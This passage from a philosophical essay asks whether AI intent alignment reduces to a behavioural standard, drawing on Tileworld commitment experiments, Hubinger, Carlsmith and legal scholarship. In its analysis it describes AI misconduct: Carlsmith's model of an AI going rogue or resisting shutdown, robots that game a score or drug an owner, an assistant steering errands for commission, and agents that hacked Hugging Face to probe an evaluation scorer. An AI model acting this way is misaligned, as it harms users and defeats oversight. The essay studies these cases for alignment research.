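| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan doesn't change |
| There is a spare tube on site, and it is worse | Sticks to the plan | Yes |
| The spare tube is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Sticks to the plan | No |
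| The spare tube is slightly better, but comparing the two would displace important work | Sticks to the plan | Yes |

Rosie is called *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it doesn't. No override can always be right about when to reconsider, because an agent that could tell in advance exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change could make the change without deliberating. Making Rosie less cautious therefore makes it more likely to miss something worth reconsidering.

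Suppose Rosie finds a spare tube on ten jobs, and comparing the tubes takes 3 minutes each time. On two of the jobs, using the spare would save 10 minutes each. If Rosie always compares, it saves 20 minutes but spends 30, so it would do better never to compare. If comparing takes only 1 minute, Rosie should always compare, because it saves 20 minutes and spends 10.

With the 3-minute comparison, the better policy makes Rosie use the inferior tube twice. Bratman and colleagues say that a well-designed agent deserves no criticism for being in the last situation in the table, even though it does something worse than an alternative it knows about. Russell likewise judges the program rather than each action. In a later article on the stability of intention, Bratman conjectures that an unrestricted "two-tier consequentialism", which judges habits by their results and particular decisions by the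 habits behind them, may suit designing a planner with limited resources. He prefers a restricted version for reflective planners like us.

### How deliberation ends in an intention

The design doesn't specify how the agent weighs the options that pass the filter. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, by the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, gives a formal account of this step. It represents each way the world might be as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. The *belief worlds* contain everything the agent thinks it could do. Removing the branches that the agent doesn't consider worth pursuing leaves the *goal worlds*, and removing all but the best of the remaining branches leaves the *intention worlds*.

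Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. He can stand for the House again, which he is sure to win, stand for the Senate, or retire. He can also hold an opinion poll first. Retirement appears in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds, because he doesn't seriously consider it. He values winning a Senate seat at 300, keeping his House seat at 200 and losing a Senate race at 100, so standing for the Senate is better only if his chance of winning is above one half.

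The probability that the poll favours the Senate is 0.42. Suppose, to complete the example, that the poll is free and that his chance of winning is 60% after a favourable result and 20% after an unfavourable one. Standing for the Senate is then worth 220 after a favourable result and 140 after an unfavourable one. If he holds the poll and follows its advice, his expected payoff is

(0.42 × 220) + (0.58 × 200) = 208.4

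This beats the 200 he gets by standing for the House without a poll and the 173.6 he can expect by standing for the Senate without one. In his intention worlds, Phil holds the poll and then acts on the result.

Rao and Georgeff require an agent that intends an option to also have it as a goal and believe that it is available. This clearly separates the three attitudes in a logical model, but a program that acted like Phil need not store any of these trees. The calculation also does not show how long Phil should stick to his decision once the campaign begins. Experiments are needed to determine whether that kind of commitment is worthwhile.

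### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for such experiments. A robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and fills holes with tiles to score points, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher chooses. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for controlling reasoning to depend heavily on the environment.

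The first version was a limited test of Bratman's theory because the robot's only type of goal was filling holes, so it had little to deliberate about. Pollack and Ringuette recognised that when deliberation is extremely simple, a separate filter may be redundant.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish one plan before considering another, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment could improve performance and that the results depended on how fast the world changed.

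In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer version. The robot now needed fuel, could build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and earned more points for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to consider every change it noticed. She scored the agents by *effectiveness*, a normalised measure of points earned.

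The most committed agent had the higher average at every rate of change. The difference was most reliable at a rate of 20 and was not statistically significant at the slowest rate, 1, or the fastest, 60. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because an agent sometimes had time to complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly every task.

Pollack attributes the rise and fall in the value of commitment to two opposing effects. When the world changes faster, more options appear and the agent has less time to consider each, so ignoring some of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good option.

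### Deciding when to think again

The computer scientists Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, wanted agents to choose their own degree of commitment as they went along. They treat deliberation as one more action whose value an agent can estimate:

value of deliberating = expected gain from a better next action − cost of the time it takes

The agent deliberates if it estimates that doing so has positive net value. Otherwise, it takes the next step of its current plan. The idea comes from earlier work by Russell and Eric Wefald. Schut and Wooldridge's survey *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* describes it as one of three main approaches to controlling reasoning. Bounded optimality is another.

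Computing the exact value could take longer than the deliberation itself, so their Tileworld agent uses a shortcut. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the expected number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is smaller than the distance to the hole it is heading for, it reconsiders. For example, suppose the average distance is 10 and its hole is 4 steps away. With two expected new holes, the result is 5 and the agent keeps going. With three, the result is about 3.3 and it reconsiders.

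Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one, which never replanned while carrying out a plan, and a cautious one, which replanned before every move. The world was a 20 × 20 grid on which the agents only had to visit holes. The researchers ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and the planning time from 0 to 4 steps. Effectiveness was the agent's score as a share of the score it could in principle have achieved.

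When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one at rates of change below about 28, and worse at higher rates. The adaptive agent did better than both at every rate. When a plan took 4 time steps to make, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. To reach a hole 10 steps away, the bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 time steps, whereas the cautious agent plans before each of its 10 moves and needs 50, by which time the hole may have gone. With the 4-step planning time, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

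Only the results with slow planning clearly support Bratman's explanation. When planning takes no time, an agent has none to save, so the bold agent's lead in slowly changing worlds must have another cause. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it is natural to stick to a plan when the world is unlikely to change.

Schut and Wooldridge also found that the adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer. This seems to conflict with Bratman's explanation, because if commitment exists to save thought, one might expect more of it when thinking is slower. They explain that more can happen while the agent is planning, so it does better to replan sooner. The shortcut may also be partly responsible, because it counts new holes but does not account for planning time. Slower planning can therefore prompt more reconsideration without making it more worthwhile.

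### Commitment in people and in trained networks

Cariani credits the philosopher Richard Holton with discussing psychological evidence that people have states like Bratman's intentions, as opposed to arguments that such states would be useful. More recent evidence comes from *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng et al., 2023), in which people played navigation games with two equally desirable destinations. Sometimes an unexpected drift pushed a player off course and made the other destination the better choice. People tended to keep going to their original destination, whereas a simulated player that acted only on its desires would have switched.

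This suggests that a choice has an influence beyond that of the desires that led to it. It doesn't show that the players were saving thought, because comparing two destinations in a small game takes little effort. They may have carried over a habit from ordinary life, where reconsidering everything would be exhausting.

Researchers could run a similar test on the Sokoban agent. While it was following a long route, they could open a shorter one and record its next moves. They could then clear the network's memory and put it in the same position. If it took the short route only after its memory was cleared, its behaviour would depend on its earlier choice as well as the current board.

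The equivalent for a language model would be to let it write a plan, offer it a better method halfway through carrying it out, and compare it with a copy that had made the same progress but had no record of the plan. Persistence alone would be weak evidence, since a model may continue a text as it began without treating anything as settled. The evidence would be stronger if the model also stopped considering options that conflicted with the plan, worked out the missing steps, and reconsidered less when it had less room to reason.

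### How much the experiments prove

In terms of V, the Tileworld results mean that for some machines and environments, a program that sticks to its commitments has a higher expected score than a similar one that keeps reconsidering them. The bold agent's record of its chosen hole works like an intention in Bratman's sense, because it poses a problem (how to get there), keeps other holes out of consideration, and stays in place while the grid changes. If a designer had only these agents to choose from and planning was slow, the best one would have intentions. Bounded optimality can therefore predict intentions, even though its definition doesn't mention them.

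However, these experiments compared only a few hand-built designs, not every program the machine could run. Pollack's 14 agents differed only in how easily they reconsidered. Schut and Wooldridge's three agents all headed for the nearest hole whenever they deliberated. A program that chose holes more cleverly might do better than any of them and need a different degree of commitment.

The experimenters also decided how long planning would take. On Schut and Wooldridge's grid, the rule "step towards the nearest hole" needs no planned route, and it makes the same moves as their cautious agent does when planning takes no time. A machine that took 4 steps to make a plan might be able to apply this rule immediately. In a fast-changing world, the rule could then outperform every agent that stopped to plan. Commitment helps when thinking takes a long time, but a better program may be able to skip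 most of that thinking.

A program could also persist in a course of action without intentions. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 leaves it unchanged between those temperatures. This prevents constant switching, but the thermostat has no plan to fill in and no options to exclude. A fused program could do something similar in Tileworld by giving extra weight to the direction it was already moving in.

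Such tricks become harder to use when an agent has many commitments at once, for the same reason that policy tables become larger than a model when there are many goals. Storing six separate decisions takes much less memory than storing a set of responses for each of their 15,625 combinations. Bratman's kind of design is therefore more plausible for an assistant that runs a household than for a robot that fills holes, but none of these experiments tested a task like running a household.

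Even clear evidence of commitment would not show whose interests a plan serves. A plan to replace the tube would guide Rosie's reasoning in the same way whether the designer wanted cheap repairs for the customer or more tube sales. To sell more tubes, the designer would omit cheap repairs from the conditions that trigger the override. Rosie would then replace the tube even when the only problem was that someone had turned the contrast off, and it would spend less time deliberating than a robot that checked for cheap repairs.

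## Whether intent alignment reduces to a standard of behaviour

Step 5 of the reduction argument holds that all a principal needs from an AI is the best behaviour its hardware allows, and that once she has this, she has no further reason to ask what the AI is trying to do. The step generalises from cases like that of Rosie the robot. A customer who had to pay for a new picture tube whenever someone turned the contrast off would have good reason to complain about Rosie, and she could use the bills as evidence without knowing whose interests the robot's plans served.

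### The case for judging by results

Suppose a principal can choose between two programs for the same machine. The first is bounded-optimal for a score that captures everything she cares about, in exactly the environments she will face. The second is trying to do what she wants. The first program's expected score is at least as high as the second's, because a bounded-optimal program does at least as well in expectation as any other program the machine can run. Choosing the second for its good intentions therefore wouldn't improve her expected results.

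Intent alignment may still reduce to a standard of behaviour even if the principal does not know how to tell the machine what she wants. The score that Russell and Subramanian define depends on the whole history of states, and a state can include a person's tastes. So the designer can include some environments in which the principal likes apples and others in which she likes oranges, and leave the program to find out which it is in. *Assistance games*, which Stuart Russell and others have proposed as a model for AI, work this way, with a person and a machine sharing a score that only the person knows.

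Suppose she likes apples in 60% of the environments and oranges in the rest. A program earns 1 point for buying the right fruit and nothing for the wrong one, and it loses 0.1 points if it interrupts her with a question. A program that always buys apples has an expected score of 0.6, while one that asks first scores 0.9. If she likes apples in 95% of the environments, asking still scores 0.9 but always buying apples scores 0.95. If the right fruit also earns 10 points instead of 1, always buying apples scores 9.5 and asking scores 9.9, so the best program is again the one that asks.

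Christiano's aligned assistant would also ask when the choice mattered enough. But a program can earn the top score here without having the goal of pleasing anyone, because when asking is worthwhile, it only needs to follow the rule "ask, then buy whatever she names".

### Two ways to divide the work

In a 2018 reply to Christiano, Rohin Shah distinguished two ways of dividing the problem of building an AI that does what people want. In the *definition–optimisation decomposition*, people first define the behaviour they want and then work out how to get it. In the *motivation–competence decomposition*, they first build a system that is trying to do what they want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

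Bounded optimality belongs with the first. The score, the environments and their probabilities define the behaviour, and finding the best program is the optimisation. Step 5 amounts to claiming that anyone who has defined the behaviour and found the best program can ignore motivation.

Shah could accept that claim, because his reasons for preferring the second approach concern the consequences of mistakes. He thinks the results may be very bad if the definition is slightly off. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. If a robot were scored on whether the floor was clear, it could get full marks for tidying a room by throwing everything out of the window. A robot that was trying to help, but wasn't very good at it, would more likely put the books on the wrong shelf. Shah also points out that people already seem to manage the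 motivation half. It is much easier to imagine someone who is trying to help than someone who could work out the optimal behaviour for another person's goals.

He concedes that motivation is a vaguer notion than definition and optimisation, which have an established mathematics. Motivation also doesn't apply to every useful system. A program that recognises handwritten digits can be very helpful, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is trying to help.

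A critic in the same discussion raised a harder case for the division. An AI that imitates a human can consult an extremely powerful question-answering system. The imitation means no harm, but it carelessly asks a question that sets off dangerous optimisation inside that system. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation did not foresee the result. When the critic asked about the two systems together, Shah replied that the combination had no single motivation. Christiano answered that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. On this view, a system can be intent-aligned in some situations and not in others, so a principal who wants to know whether her AI is aligned has to consider which situations it will face.

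### Objectives inferred from behaviour

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, defines intent alignment in a way that preserves the difference between trying and succeeding without mentioning any inner state. He calls an agent *impact aligned* if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Its *behavioural objective* is what it appears to be optimising for, or more exactly, the objective that perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring goals from actions, would recover from its behaviour. The agent is intent aligned if the *optimal* policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned.

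Hubinger's definition of intent alignment refers to the optimal policy for the agent's objective, so it sets aside the agent's mistakes. The assistant who buys apples for a woman who prefers oranges would switch if she told him, so an observer might infer that his objective is to get her what she likes. The optimal policy for that objective is to buy oranges, so he counts as intent-aligned even though he buys apples. To guarantee good behaviour as well, Hubinger adds *capability robustness*, which means the agent performs well on its behavioural objective even in situations unlike those it trained on.

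Hubinger's definition of intent alignment doesn't require a goal inside the program. He uses a separate term, inner alignment, for programs that search for actions using an objective of their own, and he says other programs can be intent-aligned without inner alignment. He would therefore reject step 4. But he doesn't equate intent alignment with behaving well, because an agent can have a harmless objective and pursue it badly.

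An agent can also behave well only because it lacks the ability to behave badly. One reader raised the case of a weak robot that aims to beat its owner at chess and can do so only by making good moves. A stronger robot with the same aim might work out how to drug her tea. Hubinger reworded his definition to refer to optimal policies, and under that wording neither robot is intent-aligned, though the weak one may never do any harm. A third robot, as weak as the first, might aim to win only by legal moves. If the two weak robots play identically, they have the same V on their present hardware. An owner considering a faster processor would still want to know which one she had, because the first robot might use the extra power to find a way to drug her.

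This example counts against step 5, but it is also a problem for Hubinger. The two weak robots make the same moves, so no method of inferring objectives from those moves can tell them apart. Testing them in more situations may not help, because neither robot can plan a poisoning in those situations either. Since every deterministic program fits some objective, the observer needs an assumption about which objectives are likely, or knowledge of how the robots work.

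### What motives have to add up to

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a lower bar for an AI's motives. In an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training but will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems.

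Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs will have alien motives, and he accepts that this would be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could and had nobody to correct it. But he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. People need AIs that follow instructions safely, and the motives of these AIs only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs they actually meet. A dangerous input is one that gives the AI an opportunity to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough for practical use even though specially altered pictures can fool them in ways that wouldn't fool a person.

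He describes an AI's incentives in terms of four things: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the actions that going rogue would require, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power at stake. Carlsmith gives no formula, but some made-up numbers show how they might combine. Suppose the AI values the power at 10 and its best permitted option at 1. A failed attempt costs it 5, and its aversion to the actions costs it 3 in any case. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, the AI goes rogue only if

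10p − 5(1 − p) − 3 > 1

The AI goes rogue when its chance of success, p, is greater than 0.6. It behaves perfectly when that chance is 20% and goes rogue when it is 90%, though its motives are the same in both cases. If its aversion were 10 instead of 3, it would refuse to go rogue even if success were certain.

An AI's good behaviour may depend on its having few opportunities to misbehave. Carlsmith is willing to rely partly on this, and he recommends restricting an AI's options as well as shaping its motives. He judges the result by how the AI behaves in a particular environment and at a particular level of ability. But predicting whether it will still behave well when its chance of success rises requires knowing something like how averse it is to misbehaving, and good conduct when that chance was 20% doesn't show this.

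Carlsmith also wants AIs to have an aversion to certain actions in themselves, as a person might refuse to lie now even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. An AI that only tried to minimize its total number of lies would lie in that case. He acknowledges that an AI which refuses to lie could find a route to power that involves no lying, a worry that grows with the number of such routes. He also concedes that alien motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new case. Relying on such motives in AIs smarter than humans seems to him extremely dangerous.

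Carlsmith also reasonably complains that people who cite an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard often ignore its good behaviour in other unfamiliar situations. If tests can provide evidence of bad motives, they can also provide evidence of good ones.

### Rare cases and the size of the stakes

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) proposes a standard based only on behaviour. An agent has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, for almost all the people it deals with or affects. Minai models this standard on bounded rationality. He argues that stronger alignment is impossible for a general agent, even in principle, because the autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning that make it useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. In his view, people should expect about as much from such an agent as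 from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

Minai also argues that nobody can anticipate all the situations such an agent will meet, and that its values may change as it learns. If he is right, people can check whether its behaviour has almost always been acceptable so far, but not whether it will stay that way, so an agent that has passed the test might need to be tested again.

"Almost always" is also a poor guide when the exceptions are serious, and an expected score can have the same fault. Suppose that ordinary cases have a probability of 0.999 and rare ones a probability of 0.001:

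| Program | Ordinary cases | Rare cases | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89995 |
| Careless | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89920 |
| Careless but slightly quicker | 0.901 | 0.10 | 0.90020 |
| Careless, with a loss of 1,000 in rare cases | 0.90 | −1,000 | −0.10090 |

The careful program's expected score is only 0.00075 higher than the careless one's, so a careless program that scored 0.001 higher in ordinary cases would come out ahead. If the rare cases are ones in which a household robot might burn the house down, a score of 0.10 is far too high for them. If the designer instead scores them as a loss of 1,000 points, the careless program's expected score falls to about −0.10, and she would never install it. But it still behaves acceptably 99.9% of the time, so it might well satisfy Minai's definition.

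As a defender of the reduction argument can say, the designer used the wrong score at first, but she also has to get the probabilities right. If she believed that the rare cases had a probability of one in ten million, a loss of 1,000 would lower the average score by only 0.0001, and a program that scored 0.901 in ordinary cases would again have the higher average. Testing might not correct her, because if she tried the program on 1,000 randomly chosen cases, there would be a 37% chance that none was rare. She would need about 3,000 cases to reduce that chance to 5%.

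The designer could judge programs by their worst case instead of their average. The careful program would then score 0.85 and the first two careless ones 0.10, however improbable the rare cases were. This standard is still behavioural, but it errs in the opposite direction by giving rare cases too much weight. A program that scored 0.86 in every case would beat the careful one, although it would do worse 999 times in 1,000. The standard also covers only the cases the designer has thought of.

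### Mistakes and contrary aims

No program is known to be bounded-optimal for anything as complicated as running a household. Real AIs fall short of the best possible score, and we can't tell why from the size of the shortfall. For example, two shopping assistants could each score 0.80 by getting 80 errands in 100 right. The first misreads 20 of the shopping lists. The second reads every list correctly, but on 20 errands it goes to an overpriced shop that pays a commission to the assistant's manufacturer.

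The two assistants need different remedies. With better hardware, the first might misread only 10 lists, while the second might find 30 opportunities to earn a commission. Their scores would then be 0.90 and 0.70. A principal who looked only at the original scores would have no reason to expect the same upgrade to help one and harm the other. Christiano's definition would give her one, because it separates an assistant's motives from its knowledge and ability.

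The defender can reply that all of this is behaviour. A list of the second assistant's bad purchases would show that they come from one shop, and the designer can test both assistants on better hardware before she sells them. This reply is correct, but it gives up part of the conclusion. V is a single number for one machine, and it doesn't record which errands went wrong or what would happen on another machine. A standard that included these things would come close to a complete description of what the assistant would do in any circumstances. Intent alignment much more plausibly reduces to facts of that kind than to a high score, but a program's bounded optimality doesn't settle those facts.

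No one could fully test such a broad standard. Take an agent that ignores the past, receives 20 yes-or-no signals and chooses between two actions. If someone observes it in 1,000 of the 2^20 combinations of signals, 1,047,576 remain untested, so 2^1,047,576 different agent functions fit the observations. A machine with little memory can't produce most of these functions, but it may still be able to produce a great many.

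A claim about intentions can help an observer choose among them. "It is trying to get her the fruit she likes" gives a prediction for every combination of signals that concerns fruit, including untried ones. The claim may be wrong, as the maze-solving network showed, so an observer who wants to rely on it needs further evidence from varied tests or the program's internals.

A defender might answer that "it buys whatever fruit she asks for" predicts just as much without mentioning intentions. That is true while the shop has everything she asks for. When the shop has run out of oranges, the defender's description gives no prediction, but someone who thinks the assistant is trying to please her will expect it to look for a good substitute, perhaps tangerines. The defender can add a rule about substitutes, and another for when the shop is closed. The list of rules will grow with each new situation,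 while the claim about what the assistant is trying to do stays the same length.

### A faster machine as a test of trying

Asymptotic bounded optimality, the weaker of Russell and Subramanian's two standards, suggests a middle position. In their worst-case version, a program l meets the standard if there is some speed-up k and some level of complexity n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

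V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory, and V* is a program's lowest score across environments of complexity n. Russell and Subramanian explain that such a program is "basically along the right lines" and only needs a better machine. An average-case version uses the expected score instead of the lowest and omits n.

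They were writing about good engineering and said nothing about intentions here. But one could extend their idea and say that a program is *trying* to achieve a score if it would achieve it with more computing power. This would make trying a matter of behaviour, though not of how the program behaves on its present machine.

The proposal handles some cases well. Suppose the planner that was too slow for a 3-second deadline is compared with a second planner that is just as slow. Neither finishes, so both score 0. On a machine two and a half times as fast, both finish in time. The first then scores 0.7, which beats the reflex's 0.2 on the original machine, but the second always plans a route to the wrong house, so it scores 0 at any speed. Only the first counts as trying under the test, even though the two behave identically on the original machine. The proposal also avoids one of Hubinger's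 difficulties, because the designer supplies the score and asks whether a faster machine would let the program achieve it, so nobody has to infer an objective from the planners' behaviour.

However, the test counts some programs as trying when they have no relevant aim. Any bounded-optimal program passes the average-case version with k = 1, since it does as well as every rival. The two-line reflex that collects bait and fishes therefore passes, although it contains no goal, and the robot whose inner reward for bait differs from the score also passes.

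The worst-case test also excludes some programs that clearly are trying. The one-step robot that wants only fish stays on the bank however fast its processor is, because its code looks only one step ahead. A program can also fail because its method is inefficient. Suppose a rival solves a problem of size n in n² steps, while a sincere but clumsy program tries all 2^n possibilities. At n = 10, the clumsy program needs 1,024 steps to the rival's 100, so a machine about ten times as fast would make up the difference. At n = 20, it needs over a million steps to the rival's 400, and the machine would have to be about 2,600 times as fast. No fixed speedup k is enough for every n, so the clumsy program fails the test even though nothing is wrong with what it is trying to do.

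Extra speed can also reveal a contrary aim. The definition requires the program to do well only at some k, not at larger values. The robot that wants to win at chess by any means might play superbly on a machine twice as fast and drug its owner's tea on one a hundred times as fast. Requiring the program to do well at every speed above k could fix this. Russell and Subramanian add that k should not be enormous. That seems right for trying as well, because it would be a stretch to say that a program was trying to help if it needed a machine a billion times faster to help anyone.

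Running the assistant on a faster machine may not correct his false beliefs. If he buys apples because he thinks the woman likes them, he will keep buying them unless he uses the extra time to find out more. For the test to count him as trying, it would have to give him information as well as speed. An experimenter could tell him that she prefers oranges and see whether he switches. This is still a test of behaviour, and it gives the right result as long as he believes the experimenter.

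If he doesn't switch, the experimenter can't tell whether he is indifferent to what the woman wants or distrusts the experimenter. To find out, the experimenter would have to change his belief directly without changing his goal, as the technician did with the delivery robot. So a wholly behavioural account of trying works well for programs limited only by a slow machine, but it is hard to apply to programs that may be misinformed unless we separate beliefs from goals again.

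### Courts and investigators

Judges face a practical version of step 5, because many laws make liability depend on what someone intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that humans do, so a company might escape liability by using a program instead of a person. They propose that the law rely on objective standards, which would judge conduct by how a reasonable person would have acted or what consequences were foreseeable, rather than by what anyone had in mind. The people and companies that design and use the program would have to meet these standards.

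One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a language model that, when asked about someone's crimes, lists crimes that never happened. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to apply this test to a language model. They compare the model to a defectively designed product, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing. They would still consider users' intentions, and would have the law treat it as malice when a person designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure and then publishes the result.

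Ayres and Balkin justify this difference by appealing to human liberty. If the law punished every false statement regardless of intent, people would be afraid to say true and useful things. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, when it required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood the fear he was causing. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. Their argument leaves open whether intentions matter for predicting what a program will do.

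"The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" still allows the law to attribute intentions to AI programs. Where the law requires an intention, the paper proposes presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If one shopping assistant caused losses because it misread lists and another because it earned commissions, and the losses were foreseeable in both cases, this presumption would assign both the same intention. That may be a sensible way to decide who should compensate the customer, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out which assistant needed to read lists more accurately.

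In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reply that intent in law was never simply a matter of someone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay suggest factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They would hold the humans behind the AI responsible and oppose making it a legal person.

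To support this, they tested whether AI agents would keep pursuing an objective through repeated failures and whether the agents would devise negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. An agent that tries one method after another and never succeeds may score zero, but its persistence is some evidence of its goal. So even when courts infer intent entirely from conduct, they can consider features of that conduct that an expected score leaves out.

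Accident investigators have different needs from a court. When a group of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in 2026, it was clear without a theory of intention that they had behaved badly, but investigators still wanted to understand how the agents had reasoned. Two members of the evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to do so for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such inquiries to establish whether an agent took active steps to deceive people, and whether it would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. The second question is about behaviour, but no record of the incident can answer it directly.

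noze's company blog post *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, in METR's reconstruction, the agents' motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so investigators can't simply take an agent's recorded words as evidence of its aims. If the reconstruction is right, a developer who only improved security at Hugging Face after the attack would leave the agents with the same reason to look for information about the scorer elsewhere.
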